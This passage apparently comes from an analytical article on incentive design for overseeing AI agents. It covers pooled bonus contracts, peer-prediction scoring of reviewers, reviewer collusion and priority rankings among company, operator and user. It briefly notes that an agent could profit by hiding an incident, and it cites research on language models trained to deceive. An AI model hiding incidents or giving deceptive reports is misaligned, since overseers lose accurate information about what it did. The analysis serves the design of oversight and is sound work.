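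Pooling can nevertheless make a truthful contract cheaper. The coordinator could treat two coding tasks as one larger task and use the joint bonus inside an IIVCG contract. The minimum stake for each of two overseers would fall from 1.125 to about 0.72 per task, and it would approach 0.5 as the number of tasks grew. However, the record would need better protection, because hiding a single incident would be worth 1,001 to the agent when the count of clean results is just below the limit.

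### Scoring reports against one another

If nobody can verify what happened, the coordinator can compare reports from different reviewers, which is called peer scoring. Paying reviewers only for agreeing is a mistake. Suppose 10% of tasks end in an incident, and two reviewers independently see signs of one after 80% of incidents and 10% of clean results. A reviewer who sees signs of an incident should expect the other to have seen them only 43% of the time. If payment depends only on agreement, that reviewer should report a clean result.

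A better score treats each report as a prediction of the other one. In the version that Bergemann and colleagues use, a report that implies a probability β(s) for each possible report s by the other reviewer earns

2β(s) − Σ β(s′)²

when the other reports s, where the sum covers all the possible reports s′. A reviewer who sees an alarm implies a 43% chance that the other sees one too, and a reviewer who sees none implies about 12%. If the other reviewer is honest, an honest report scores about 0.2 more on average than a false one. The coordinator can multiply the scores until this difference outweighs any reason to lie. If someone offered a reviewer 3 for a false verdict, for example, it would have to multiply them by at least 15.4.

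Bergemann and colleagues apply this method to AI agents. They prove that it can implement any rule the agents are able to carry out, under strong conditions:

- Everything an agent might privately know must lead it to a different belief about the other agents.
- The designer must know what those beliefs are.
- Rewards must be free and unlimited, since the designer may need very large ones when beliefs differ only slightly.

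The first condition is a problem when the coordinator wants overseers' valuations rather than facts about an incident. If the developer's value is independent of the regulator's, the developer's belief about the regulator's value is the same whatever its own value is, so no score can distinguish an honest report from a false one. The third condition may hold for a model in training, but it doesn't hold for institutions that pay and receive money.

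Honesty is also no longer a dominant strategy, because it is best only if the others are honest. If both reviewers always say "clean", each scores about 0.97, compared with an average of 0.75 if both report what they see. Peer scoring therefore works badly against collusion, and lazy reviewers could both end up always saying "clean" without colluding. Occasional audits would help, if the coordinator can carry out any.

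According to Bergemann and colleagues, Qiu and others (2026) found that peer scoring could recover most of the accuracy that language models had lost when researchers trained them to deceive. An expert model supplied the probabilities, so the designer didn't have to know the models' beliefs.

### A fixed order of priority

AI companies mostly settle conflicts between overseers by ranking the overseers. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives weight to instructions from Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on the model) and users, roughly in that order. It also gives users some protections that operators can't remove. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the businesses that use its models, then instructions from users.

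A strict ranking of overseers gives none of them a reason to misstate their preferences. The company sets the limits, the operator chooses within them, and the user chooses from what the operator leaves open. An overseer's report can't enlarge the set of options it chooses from, as Wojtowicz and colleagues require. The ranking needs no money, probabilities or verified outcomes to decide what the agent should do. A user also gains nothing by opening extra accounts.

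The drawback is that the result depends on who comes first rather than on who has the most at stake. For the three overseers who value a clean result at 5, 0.5 and 0.5 and share the delay equally, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Decision | Total expected gain over hasty work |
|---|---|---|
| VCG payments | careful | 1.4 |
| Majority vote | hasty | 0 |
| Random dictatorship, equal weights | careful a third of the time | 0.47 |
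| Fixed priority, overseer with value 5 first | careful | 1.4 |
| Fixed priority, another overseer first | hasty | 0 |

A ranking also leaves overseers with reasons to lie about facts. A user may pretend to be the operator, or an operator may invent a business reason for an instruction the model would otherwise refuse. The model therefore has to work out who gave each instruction, which can be difficult when instructions arrive through documents and web pages.

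Regulators have no place of their own in such a ranking, but they influence the model through laws that limit what the company at the top may allow. This works for a regulator that wants to forbid something outright, but it does not let the regulator express how much it would value slightly more careful work.
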